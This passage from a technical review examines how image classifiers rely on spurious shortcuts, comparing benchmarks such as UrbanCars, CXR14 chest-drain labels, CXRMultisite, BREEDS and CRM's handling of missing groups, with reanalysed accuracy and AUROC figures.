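| Both shortcuts match | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Under ordinary training, a helpful background cancels out a misleading object, so the car determines the prediction. Suppressing the background removes that help, and the network then misclassifies images with a misleading object. The lowest total still rises, from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proved that in this model, suppressing one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even if other groups do worse. In the UrbanCars results, accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead also rose with every treatment.

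The model also predicts that partial treatment is enough when the core feature's vote is larger than the votes of the remaining shortcuts combined. With two shortcuts at 95%, the car would have to indicate the right class in more than 361 of every 362 training images. With one shortcut left, it would have to do so in more than 95% of images.

To test the model on photographs, Alavi gave Waterbirds a second shortcut, a watermark that matched the class in 90% of training images. Replacing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Varying both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. *MiMu* (2025) describes the reverse effect, in which adding a watermark to training images that already had a background shortcut made a network rely less on the background.

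Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose a remedy called the last layer ensemble. It makes copies of the training images with a new background or a new object, trains one final layer on the originals and one on each kind of copy, and learns how much weight to give each layer for a new image. Its accuracy was 94.6% when the background was misleading, 94.0% when the object was and 90.8% when both were. The method needs no shortcut labels for training, but someone must know what the shortcuts are and have outlines of the car and object to make the edited copies. It also used labels for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training.

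Alavi's method has a similar limitation. Its accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group was 94.1% when it used the benchmark's own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects, but 72.0% when it used edits from an image generator, many of which did not change the shortcut. DFR reached 86.9% and ERM reached 20.0%.

Evidence of the Whac-A-Mole effect in ordinary photographs is weaker. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, so the shortcut is strong. But there is only slight evidence that reducing reliance on texture makes the watermark matter more. The watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three images, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class.

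### Comparing the benchmarks

| Benchmark | Images | Control over the correlation | Misleading attributes | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Waterbirds | pasted | exact | background | 56 |
| MetaShift, indoor and outdoor | photographs | by selecting photographs | setting | 196 |
| NICO++ | photographs | limited by the supply of photographs | one of six contexts | 0 |
| Spawrious | generated | exact | one of six backgrounds | 0 |
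| UrbanCars | pasted | exact | background and object | 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | photographs, pasted for some tests | in the test set only | background | no group labels |

SpuCoAnimals, like MetaShift, uses selected photographs. Spawrious looks more natural than UrbanCars and can supply as many images as needed, but its pictures reflect the image generator's biases. UrbanCars is the least natural of the newer sets. *MiMu* points out that the objects in UrbanCars have a fixed size and position, which may make the second shortcut unusually easy to learn. UrbanCars is still the best choice in the table for testing whether a method merely moves a network from one shortcut to another.

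### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks cover more shortcuts or more natural ones. Alavi tested networks on cat and dog photographs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the class in 95% of the 8,000 training images, so the expected number of images in which none of the four matched the class was 0.05. ERM scored 99.2% on data like the training set and 0.0% on the worst of the 16 groups. Even with group labels, group DRO reached only 34.4% and DFR 43.6%, because the rarest groups were almost empty. Varying all four shortcuts in training raised the worst-group score to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% the network could achieve from the animal alone. Stylized Meta-Album also has far more groups, with 400 per dataset.

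*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces AnimalsMetaCoCo, a set of animal photographs with several classes and contexts. Its correlations are weaker than those in the paper's other datasets, and its classes are unequal in size. The paper also uses Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs contain a misleading object but not the class. If a network labels a photograph of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when no bird is present, it must be relying on the feeder, and showing this requires no group labels.

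*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that datasets such as UrbanCars and Spawrious cover few correlations and require researchers to know them in advance. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, starts from mistakes that GPT-4o made on questions about real images. People and models then picked out the mistakes that seemed to come from a spurious correlation, using generated images to help check them. The benchmark covers 124 kinds of correlation, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones. The best of the 15 vision-language models tested scored 37.9%. Starting from one model's errors reveals shortcuts that nobody thought to build into a dataset, but it also selects questions that are hard for GPT-4o and perhaps for similar models. The score therefore does not measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

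## How well do the methods handle spurious cues in medical images?

A chest X-ray can show both a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, and the drain that doctors often insert to treat it. Seah and colleagues (2021) explain how this creates a spurious correlation in public datasets such as CXR14, a collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Many patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain, and the labels don't record which ones. A classifier can therefore do well on the whole test set by recognising drains, yet do worse on patients without one.

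A classifier that relies on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax works best on patients whom doctors have already treated. Patients without a tube need attention first, and the American College of Radiology recommends that radiologists read their suspected cases before those of patients with one.

### Subclasses without labels

The chest drain is an example of hidden stratification, in which a classifier does much worse on a subclass that the labels don't identify. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, argues that medical labels are usually too coarse. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and subsolid tumours, at the centre of the lung and at its edge. It measures the effect in three ways: adding the missing labels, looking for patterns in a model's errors, and using algorithms such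 as unsupervised learning to find the subclasses. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

*No Subclass Left Behind* gives two reasons a classifier can do badly on a subclass. The subclass may be rare, in which case group labels and group DRO can help, or it may look more like the other class, which limits how well any classifier can do. Both reasons could apply to collapsed lungs without a chest drain. These collapses may be small and hard to see, so the shortcut may not explain the whole performance gap.

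Researchers disagree about how easily an audit can find such subclasses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting results by recorded attributes misses anything the records leave out. It also argues that clustering a network's features is unlikely to help, because training tends to make the network ignore variation irrelevant to the task.

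*No Subclass Left Behind* argues that if a network is more accurate on one subclass of a class than on another, their features must differ somewhat, because identical features would produce identical predictions. The difference in features may still be too small for a clustering algorithm to detect. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods such as group DRO, JTT and DFR assume that developers can identify or approximate the groups, but clinically relevant failures do not always match the available records.

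### The chest-drain benchmark

CXR14 became a benchmark for group robustness after researchers labelled chest drains in some of its images. The labels cover only validation and test images of patients with a pneumothorax. The validation set has 10,714 images without a pneumothorax, 204 with a pneumothorax but no drain, and 300 with both. There is no labelled group of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, such as those whose lung has re-expanded.

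Accuracy is a poor measure here because a classifier that never reported a pneumothorax would be right on more than 95% of the validation images. The benchmark instead uses AUROC, the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, however rare the illness is.

The benchmark calculates one AUROC for ill patients with drains and another for ill patients without, using the same healthy patients for comparison, and reports the lower one. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of ill patients in each group. A classifier with an AUROC of 95% with drains and 69% without would have an overall AUROC of about 84% on the validation images, but 69% in an emergency room where nobody had a drain yet.

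The 2022 experiments that compared robust training with better backbones also covered this benchmark. A DenseNet-121 with ordinary training (ERM) scored 68.8% on the lower AUROC, and refitting its last layer raised that to 71.6%. Giving the rarer class more weight scored 71.3%, or 72.5% with refitting. The experiments could not include Group DRO because the training images have no drain labels. Standard DFR balances the four groups, which was impossible here because there were no healthy patients with drains, so the refitting used all the validation images.

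These gains are small, given a standard error of about two points for 204 ill patients and an AUROC of about 69%. Altering the training images made a larger difference. After refitting, the AUROC was about 70% with the usual cropping and flipping and 75% when random rectangles of each training image were covered with grey. The rectangles may sometimes have hidden the drain, which would have forced the network to use other evidence.

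At least one system performs well on patients without drains. Seah and colleagues, a team that included Oakden-Rayner, tested a network that they describe as comprehensively trained. Its AUROC was 98.1% for simple pneumothorax and 99.7% for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind. They treated differences of more than five points as clinically significant, and by that criterion the network performed no worse in any subgroup than on the whole test set. A subgroup could therefore score several points lower and still pass, but even 93% would be far above the scores on the benchmark.

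### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The skin-lesion benchmark uses photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The classifier must tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. Garg and colleagues used 19,124 training images and 2,392 test images. The table gives AUROC for all lesions, for those without a patch, and for a histopathology subset, presumably lesions diagnosed from a tissue sample.

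| Method | All lesions | No patch | Histopathology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 95.7% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| Group DRO | 93.3% | 92.3% | 87.5% |
| DFR | 95.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |
| JTT | 89.2% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| GEORGE | 92.7% | 91.2% | 87.6% |
| Neural classification tree | 95.9% | 92.4% | 88.0% |

No remedy clearly beats ERM on lesions without a patch. ERM scores higher on the full set of lesions, probably because the patches make many benign lesions easy to recognise. Group DRO loses some of that advantage and improves very little on lesions without a patch.

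Networks seem to use the patches. In heat maps from the neural classification tree, the branch for easy benign lesions focused on the coloured patch, while the branch for hard ones focused on the lesion. The maps cover only five images per branch, but they are consistent with how the tree sorted the data, since it sent 99.7% of benign lesions with a patch to the easy branch.

However, the benchmark has no malignant lesions beside patches, so it can't show the most dangerous error, which is calling a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it. The chest-drain benchmark similarly has no healthy patients with drains. Pasting patches beside malignant lesions in the test set would test the shortcut more directly.

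### When the hospital predicts the disease

A network can also learn to recognise where an image came from. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of the state of the lungs, a case associated with Zech and colleagues (2018). The markers worked as a shortcut because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Other networks detected cancer from staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a related study of COVID-19 X-rays by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) as an example of classifiers using erroneous markings.

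CXRMultisite creates a hospital shortcut deliberately. It combines two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. Yang and colleagues subsampled them so that 90% of the pneumonia cases come from Boston and 90% of the healthy patients from Stanford. Only 1.7% of the images show pneumonia. Their published counts and percentages imply roughly these training groups:

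| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 5,170 | 574 |
| Healthy | 33,300 | 299,089 |

The main results table lists a worst-group accuracy of 50.1% for ERM and 61.8% for the best method, CRT, which refits the last layer with balanced classes. These figures conflict with the detailed results in the appendix, which list 0.0% for ERM, 1.1% for CRT and no more than 5.4% for any method without group labels.

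The appendix is more believable than the main table. ERM's accuracy there is 98.3% overall and exactly 50.0% when both classes count equally, which is what a network would score by calling every patient healthy. Such a network gets every pneumonia case wrong, so its worst-group accuracy must be zero. The main table may contain a different measure for this dataset.

The same problem affects MIMICNotes, the study's set of clinical notes. The main table gives 80.4% for ERM and 83.4% for CRT, but the appendix gives 24.2% and 73.1%. Balancing the classes therefore helped far more on the notes than the main table suggests, and far less on CXRMultisite.

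Balancing the classes failed on CXRMultisite because of the group sizes. Based on the hospital alone, the odds that a patient is healthy are about 521 to 1 at Stanford and 6.4 to 1 in Boston, so "healthy" is the better guess at both. Balancing divides both odds by 58, the overall ratio of healthy patients to pneumonia cases, which makes them 9 to 1 in favour of "healthy" at Stanford and 9 to 1 in favour of "pneumonia" in Boston. The network no longer gains by calling everybody healthy, but it can do well just by recognising the hospital.

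A rule that uses only the hospital scores almost the same as the trained networks:

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Average of two classes | Average of four groups | Worst group | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 93.1% |
| Hospital alone | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Group DRO on classes | 90.2% | 90.4% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| CRT | 90.4% | 90.2% | 51.2% | 1.1% | 93.3% |

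The AUROC of 93% is only three points higher than the AUROC from knowing the hospital alone, although 93% would normally suggest a useful pneumonia detector. Calculating AUROC separately for each hospital would expose the problem, because knowing the hospital can't help rank patients within it.

With group labels, a reweighted version of CRT had the best worst-group accuracy, 27.8%, while AUROC fell to 81.1%. That accuracy varied by 11.4 points between runs, and Yang and colleagues chose the model by its accuracy on the test set, which inflates the score. The smallest test group probably has only about 68 images. Even so, group labels clearly helped more here than class balancing alone.

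### Class balance or fairness between patients?

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also serve as separate benchmarks, in which the classifier predicts whether an X-ray has "no finding", meaning no sign of illness. The attribute combines race (White, Black or other) with gender, so its six values and the two classes make 12 groups. The misleading cue is less obvious than a drain or a hospital marker, because attribute and class are only weakly related in both datasets.

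| Worst-group accuracy | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM, no group labels | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| Best method, no group labels | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| ERM, chosen with group labels | 50.2% | 68.9% |
| Best method, with group labels | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Among methods without group labels, DFR performed best on CheXpert and focal loss performed best on MIMIC-CXR. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well.

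Nearly all the improvement on CheXpert comes from balancing the classes. Only about 10% of its X-rays have no finding. Combining that share with the published accuracies gives approximate figures for each class:

| CheXpert | ERM | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on healthy patients | 47% | 80% |
| Accuracy on ill patients | 93% | 79% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| AUROC | 85.4% | 86.0% |

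Under ERM, the worst group was only about five points below the average for healthy patients, so low accuracy affected most healthy patients, whatever their race or gender. DFR raised accuracy by about 33 points on healthy patients and 34 on the worst group. Giving the rarer class more weight reached 73.7%, and drawing equally from both classes reached 74.3%. Labels for race and gender added almost nothing to the best score.

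AUROC barely changed, so DFR hardly improved how well the network ranked patients from ill to healthy. It mainly made the network more likely to predict "no finding". Moving the ERM network's decision threshold would probably have had much the same effect.

With that change, the share of ill patients whom the classifier calls healthy rises from about 7% to 21%, or from roughly 2,000 to 6,300 people in the test set. Precision for "no finding" also falls, from 42.3% to 28.6%. A hospital that used the classifier to decide which X-rays could wait would probably prefer ERM, despite its much lower worst-group accuracy.

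The classes in MIMIC-CXR are closer in size, at about 60% and 40%. ERM correctly classifies between 76% and 80% of each class but only 68.6% of the worst group. The gap is mainly between groups of patients within the same class, so balancing the classes can't correct it. Group DRO with labels for race and gender raised worst-group accuracy to 74.4%, 5.5 points more than ERM when Yang and colleagues selected both models in the same way. Even the smallest test group should have about 900 images, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

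CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR thus pose different problems despite sharing the same task and attributes. The gain on CheXpert is weak evidence about fairness between demographic groups, while the smaller gain on MIMIC-CXR better supports the claim that group labels can reduce a gap between such groups.

### Would the corrections work at another hospital?

A correction that achieves high worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks may not work at a new hospital, where scanners, patient positioning and labelling standards can differ. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each take their training and test images from a single hospital. CXRMultisite covers two, but Yang and colleagues split its images at random, so the training and test sets contain images from the same two hospitals in about the same proportions.

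Ignoring the hospital can also be wrong. If pneumonia really is more common at one hospital, the same X-ray should lead to a higher estimated probability there, just as gender helps classify ambiguous hair colour in CelebA. Suppose the lungs in an X-ray have an appearance that is 20 times as common among pneumonia patients as among healthy ones. With the proportions in CXRMultisite, the probability of pneumonia would be about 76% for a patient in Boston and under 4% for one at Stanford. Subsampling created the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sites, but real hospitals also treat different mixes of patients.

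The risk is that the network infers how common the disease is from markings in the image. At a third hospital, it might treat a patient as if they came from Boston because the markings look similar. A safer approach is to train on data in which the hospital does not predict the disease, then adjust the odds using the local frequency. This requires a reliable estimate of that frequency, and it assumes that ill patients at the new hospital look like the ill patients in the training data, and healthy patients like the healthy ones.

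The adjustment also matters after class balancing. On CheXpert, DFR's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 25.6%, compared with 5.0% for ERM. A network trained as if half the patients were healthy will overestimate the probability of "no finding" when only 10% actually are. Multiplying the odds of "no finding" by one ninth would correct for the difference in frequency, but it would also undo most of the gain in worst-group accuracy.

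A chest drain is also real evidence of the condition that the classifier is looking for, since doctors insert one to treat it. The classifier therefore needs to work when there is no drain, but it doesn't necessarily need to ignore drains. It is harder to decide whether a classifier should use race or gender. If a disease is more common in one group, using that fact can improve average accuracy while causing more missed cases in the other group, and no benchmark score can determine how to weigh the added accuracy against the missed cases.

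## What happens when a group is missing from training?

The chest-drain benchmark has no healthy patients with drains, and the skin-lesion benchmark has no malignant lesions beside coloured patches. When such a group is missing from the training set, balancing the groups cannot help. Reweighting minimises a weighted sum of the groups' training losses, $\sum_g w_g \hat{L}_g$, and a group without examples has no loss to weight. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images, because the smallest group is empty.

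Suppose someone deletes the 56 waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set. One classifier predicts "waterbird" for every waterbird and for no other bird. Another predicts it only for waterbirds on a water background. Both classify every remaining training image correctly, so their training accuracy is the same however the images are weighted. But the second classifier misclassifies every new image of a waterbird on land, while the first classifies them all correctly.

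Here the class and the background both occur in training, but never together. A training set can also lack a whole subclass. If its only dogs are poodles and terriers, a Dalmatian is a new kind of dog rather than a new combination of things the network has learned.

### Unseen subclasses

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built four tasks that test models on subclasses missing from training. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broad classes such as "bear", then randomly assigned half of the subclasses in each to training and half to testing. In the Living-17 task, for example, the training set has sloth bears and American black bears, the test set has polar bears and brown bears, and the correct label for all four is "bear".

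ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that often groups things that look nothing alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand so that related classes look similar and classes on the same level are about equally broad.

The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy after ordinary training (ERM). For the last column, the final layer was refitted on labelled training images of the unseen subclasses.

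| Task | Subclasses per broad class | Seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen, last layer refitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points on unseen subclasses, and refitting recovered more than half of the loss in every task. The features therefore carry much of the information needed to classify the new subclasses. However, refitting requires labelled examples of those subclasses, so it cannot be used until such examples are available.

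Some of the drop comes from how the tasks define their classes. In Entity-30, the training "fruit" are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, while the test "fruit" include buckeyes, corn and acorns. A model can't learn from the training photographs that an acorn counts as fruit. The "carnivore" class is much easier, with three dog breeds and a ferret in training and four other dog breeds in the test. When Santurkar and colleagues put distantly related subclasses on opposite sides of the training-test split, instead of splitting at random, accuracy on the unseen subclasses fell considerably further.

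Paid annotators looked at 20 training photographs from each of two broad classes, without being told the class names, and sorted 12 new photographs into the two classes. Their accuracy was only slightly lower on unseen subclasses than on seen ones, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network beat the annotators on seen subclasses but did worse on unseen ones.

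The annotators had an advantage, though, because someone shown sloth bears and black bears will recognise them as bears and has probably seen a polar bear before. Their results show that the broad classes make sense to people, but not that the training photographs alone contain enough information to recognise the unseen subclasses.

### Did any change to training help?

Santurkar and colleagues tried four changes meant to make a network rely on sturdier features. None of them helped much:

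- **Erasing random blocks** of the training images changed accuracy on unseen subclasses by between −0.7 and +1.4 points across two networks and four tasks.
- **Gaussian noise** and **stylised images**, which replace the original textures, lowered it by 7 to 16 points. They did not tune these methods thoroughly.
- **Adversarial training**, which trains on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, changed a ResNet-50's accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 points in its milder form. After refitting the last layer, this network did 0.8 to 2.3 points better than one with ordinary training, but a smaller ResNet-18 did 0.4 to 1.8 points worse.

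The paper describes the benefits of erasing and adversarial training as small but non-trivial, based on relative accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen subclasses divided by accuracy on seen ones. That ratio can rise just because the network gets worse on the seen subclasses. On Entity-30, stronger adversarial training raised the ratio from 57.3% to 58.9%, while accuracy on unseen subclasses fell from 51.2% to 51.0%.

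### Why the Living17 scores are so low

Yang and colleagues included Living-17 in their comparison of twelve datasets. Their main results table lists a worst-group accuracy of 27.7% for ERM and 33.1% for the best method, a reweighted version of CRT, but according to the detailed results in the appendix, these are average accuracies. Living-17 has no attribute labels, so its only groups are the 17 classes. Accuracy on the worst class was 5.7% for ERM and 9.3% for the reweighted CRT, a difference of about four images, as each class has 100 test images. Random guessing would give 5.9%.

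Yang and colleagues started their Living17 networks from random weights, so the backbone had not been trained on the held-out subclasses. The usual ResNet-50 would have spoiled the test because its ImageNet pretraining includes labeled images of all those subclasses.

Yang and colleagues probably undertrained their Living17 networks, which averaged 27.7%. The ResNet-50 in the original BREEDS experiments reached 58.2%, so missing subclasses alone don't explain the lower figure. That network trained for 450 passes through the data with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Yang and colleagues trained for roughly 50 to 100 passes and tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, a range better suited to fine-tuning a pretrained network.

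The results illustrate the limits of reweighting. Living17's classes are all the same size, so weighting them by size changes nothing, and three class-reweighting methods have exactly the same scores as ERM. Balancing also cannot explain the higher average of the reweighted CRT, which may come from the extra round of training for the last layer.

### Deleting one combination

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) adapted existing benchmarks to test models on combinations of attributes not seen in training. They made four versions of Waterbirds, each with one of the four groups deleted from the training and validation sets, and left the test set unchanged. They did the same with CelebA, MetaShift and the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments, deleting one group at a time.

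Yang and colleagues had already removed some groups from the NICO++ training set, namely combinations of object and context with fewer than 75 images, so this dataset needed less work. Mahajan and colleagues removed the same groups from the validation set too.

Their method, compositional risk minimization (CRM), uses the groups that are present to work out what the missing one should look like. It assumes that the distribution of images in each group has the form

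$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)} \exp\big(-E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a)\big).$$

The energy $E_1$ measures how badly image $x$ fits class $y$, and $E_2$ measures how badly it fits attribute value $a$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The important assumption is that the two energies add.

Suppose a photograph of a gull in front of bamboo has the following total energies, and that waterbirds on land are missing from training.

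| | Water | Land |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbird | 6 | ? |
| Landbird | 11 | 7 |

For landbirds, changing the background from water to land lowers the energy by 4. If energies add, the same change must lower it by 4 for waterbirds, so the missing value is 2. In general,

$$E(\text{waterbird, land}) = E(\text{waterbird, water}) + E(\text{landbird, land}) - E(\text{landbird, water}).$$

This can change the prediction. If we assume for simplicity that $Z$ is the same for every group, each group's weight is proportional to $e^{-E}$ times its frequency. With the training counts of the three remaining groups, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 in favour of "landbird". Adding the fourth group and giving all four the same frequency changes the odds to about 148 to 1 in favour of "waterbird".

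### How CRM works in practice

Modelling the full distribution of images would be very difficult, so CRM trains a classifier instead:

1. **Train a network to predict the group**, meaning the class and attribute together. The score for each group is $-E_1 - E_2$, plus the logarithm of the group's share of the training data, minus a learned offset $B$. This step needs group labels for the training set.
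2. **Compute a new offset for every group**, including the missing one. Writing $z$ for a group and $E(x,z)$ for its total energy, the offset is

$$B^*(z) = \log \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{e^{-E(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{-E(x,z') - B(z')}}\right],$$

where the average is over training images and the sum is over the groups present in training.

3. **Give every group the same frequency**, convert the scores into probabilities, and add up the probabilities of the groups that share a class.

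The offset $B^*$ stands in for $\log Z$, up to a constant that is the same for all groups. The denominator is proportional to how common images like $x$ are in the training data. Dividing by it corrects for the training images coming from other groups. The estimate may still be poor if few training images resemble the missing group.

The second step makes a large difference. When Mahajan and colleagues used the learned offsets instead of the new ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA.

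### Which gaps can CRM fill?

CRM can work out a missing group only if the training groups determine its energy. To state this exactly, write a waterbird as $(1,0)$, a landbird as $(0,1)$, water as $(1,0)$ and land as $(0,1)$, then join the two codes. Waterbirds on land become $(1,0,0,1)$, and

$$(1,0,0,1) = (0,1,0,1) - (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,1,0).$$

The right-hand side contains the three training groups, with coefficients of $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. Mahajan and colleagues define the discrete affine hull of the training groups as the set of all groups that can be written this way, with coefficients that add up to one. They proved that CRM gives the best possible predictions for groups in this set if the energies add, the network learns the training probabilities perfectly and the test frequencies are known. They also proved that this kind of extrapolation is impossible outside the set.

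If every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, neither missing group is in the hull, and a model trained on this data cannot separate the bird's energy from the background's. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious, a benchmark of generated dog pictures, all four breeds share the beach background, which links their energies and lets CRM fill every gap in the test set. In the many-to-many version, the two pairs of breeds share no background, so CRM cannot fill the gaps.

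CRM cannot handle the unseen subclasses in BREEDS either, since no training image provides an energy for "polar bear".

With many attributes, a small share of the combinations can be enough to cover the rest. For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, $2c(md + d\log d)$ randomly drawn combinations cover all $d^m$ with probability above $1 - 1/c$, provided $d$ is large enough. With five attributes of ten values each, about 1,460 draws would give a 90% chance of covering all 100,000 combinations.

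### How well did it do?

The table gives worst-group accuracy after one group is deleted from training, averaged over which group is deleted. No group was deleted from NICO++, which already had missing groups. Figures in brackets are for the original benchmarks. Logit correction adjusts a network's output scores for how common the groups were in training.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
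|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% (62.3%) | 42.3% (87.3%) | 75.5% (88.7%) | 78.7% (86.0%) |
| CelebA | 39.0% (52.0%) | 67.8% (91.0%) | 57.4% (90.0%) | 81.8% (89.0%) |
| MetaShift | 60.5% (63.0%) | 63.8% (80.7%) | 68.2% (80.0%) | 73.4% (74.7%) |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% (68.0%) | 34.3% (57.0%) | 54.3% (74.3%) | 58.7% (74.7%) |
| CivilComments | 55.9% (61.0%) | 61.6% (64.7%) | 65.7% (67.3%) | 67.9% (70.0%) |
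| NICO++ | 35.3% (35.3%) | 36.7% (33.7%) | 35.3% (35.3%) | 40.3% (39.0%) |

Group DRO beat ERM by 25 points on the original Waterbirds but had no advantage once a group was missing. Removing a group lowered CRM's score by only about seven points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. CRM's advantage over group DRO is limited to missing groups, since group DRO did better on the original versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift.

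CRM's clearest success is on CelebA, where it beat group DRO by 14 points. When Mahajan and colleagues added three more attributes to CelebA, CRM's lead over the next-best method grew to 28.9 points. Its 3.2-point lead over logit correction on Waterbirds is less certain, because the two scores have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.8 points over three seeds.

The NICO++ results are weak evidence, because the worst test groups again seem to contain only a few images.

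The averages also hide hard cases. In the hardest version of MultiNLI, CRM's worst-group accuracy was 31.0%.

### When do energies add?

Waterbirds suits CRM unusually well because the bird and the scene in each image come from separate photographs. If the two parts are independent once the labels are known, their probabilities multiply and their energies add. CRM's assumption that energies add then holds almost exactly, apart from complications such as scenes that already contain a bird.

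In ordinary photographs, class and background can affect each other. A duck's legs are visible on grass but hidden on a lake, so photographs of ducks on lakes and sparrows on grass would not show what a duck's legs look like. Chest drains pose a similar problem. A drain removes air from around a collapsed lung and lets the lung re-expand, so the lung's appearance depends on the combination of illness and drain.

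MultiNLI may be another example. A word such as "never" can turn agreement into contradiction, so its effect depends on the rest of the sentence pair. When a group was missing, CRM lost 16 points on MultiNLI, more than on any other dataset. CelebA does not fit this pattern. Hairstyle, gender and hair colour could easily interact in its real photographs, yet CRM lost no more on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

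When one of the four groups is missing, the training data cannot test the additive assumption, because any three distributions fit it. We can choose the two background energies to match the two landbird groups, and then choose the waterbird energy to match the waterbird group that is present. Only images from the missing group could show that the prediction for that group is wrong.

Larger tables allow a test. In NICO++, as few as 65 of the 360 cells would determine the rest, if they connect all the classes and contexts. A researcher could therefore hide a cell that has images, predict it from the others and compare the prediction with those images.

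Collecting some images of the missing group avoids the assumption. In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, even networks trained with no birds on the "wrong" background learned to recognise the birds themselves. A few dozen labelled waterbirds on land might therefore be enough to refit the last layer.

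## Do the benchmarks agree, and can they guide a choice on new data?

Few people with a new dataset can test every method, so it would help if they could use the one that did best on the published benchmarks. That is safe only if the benchmarks rank methods in roughly the same order. Bell and colleagues checked this by computing Pearson's correlation across methods for each pair of benchmarks, using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for runs with full group labels. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

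Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA and negatively with scores on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, but the second worst on NICO++, at 23.7%. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the published WILDS results.

### How much depends on a single method?

The tables published by Yang and colleagues list 19 methods with group labels and 17 without. Their scores give these correlations:

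| Benchmarks | Group labels | All methods | One method left out |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | yes | 0.38 | 0.70 (without MMD) |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | yes | −0.15 | 0.18 (without DFR) |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | no | 0.39 | −0.12 (without DFR) |

With 19 methods, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of at least about 0.46 in absolute value, and only the 0.70 correlation is that large. MMD, which penalises differences between the features of different groups, reached 83.9% on Waterbirds but 24.4% on CelebA, 38 points below ordinary training (ERM). The other 18 methods rank fairly similarly on the two benchmarks.

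The sign of the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ depends on DFR alone. Without group labels, DFR has the highest score on both benchmarks, so the most striking example of disagreement disappears.

DFR seems to do worse on NICO++ with group labels than without them, which is odd because the labels give it more information. With group labels, its average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM, and sampling error cannot explain a nine-point gap on 17,483 test images. Yang and colleagues also tried DFR with eleven pretrained backbones, and its worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was higher without group labels for ten of them and the same for the other.

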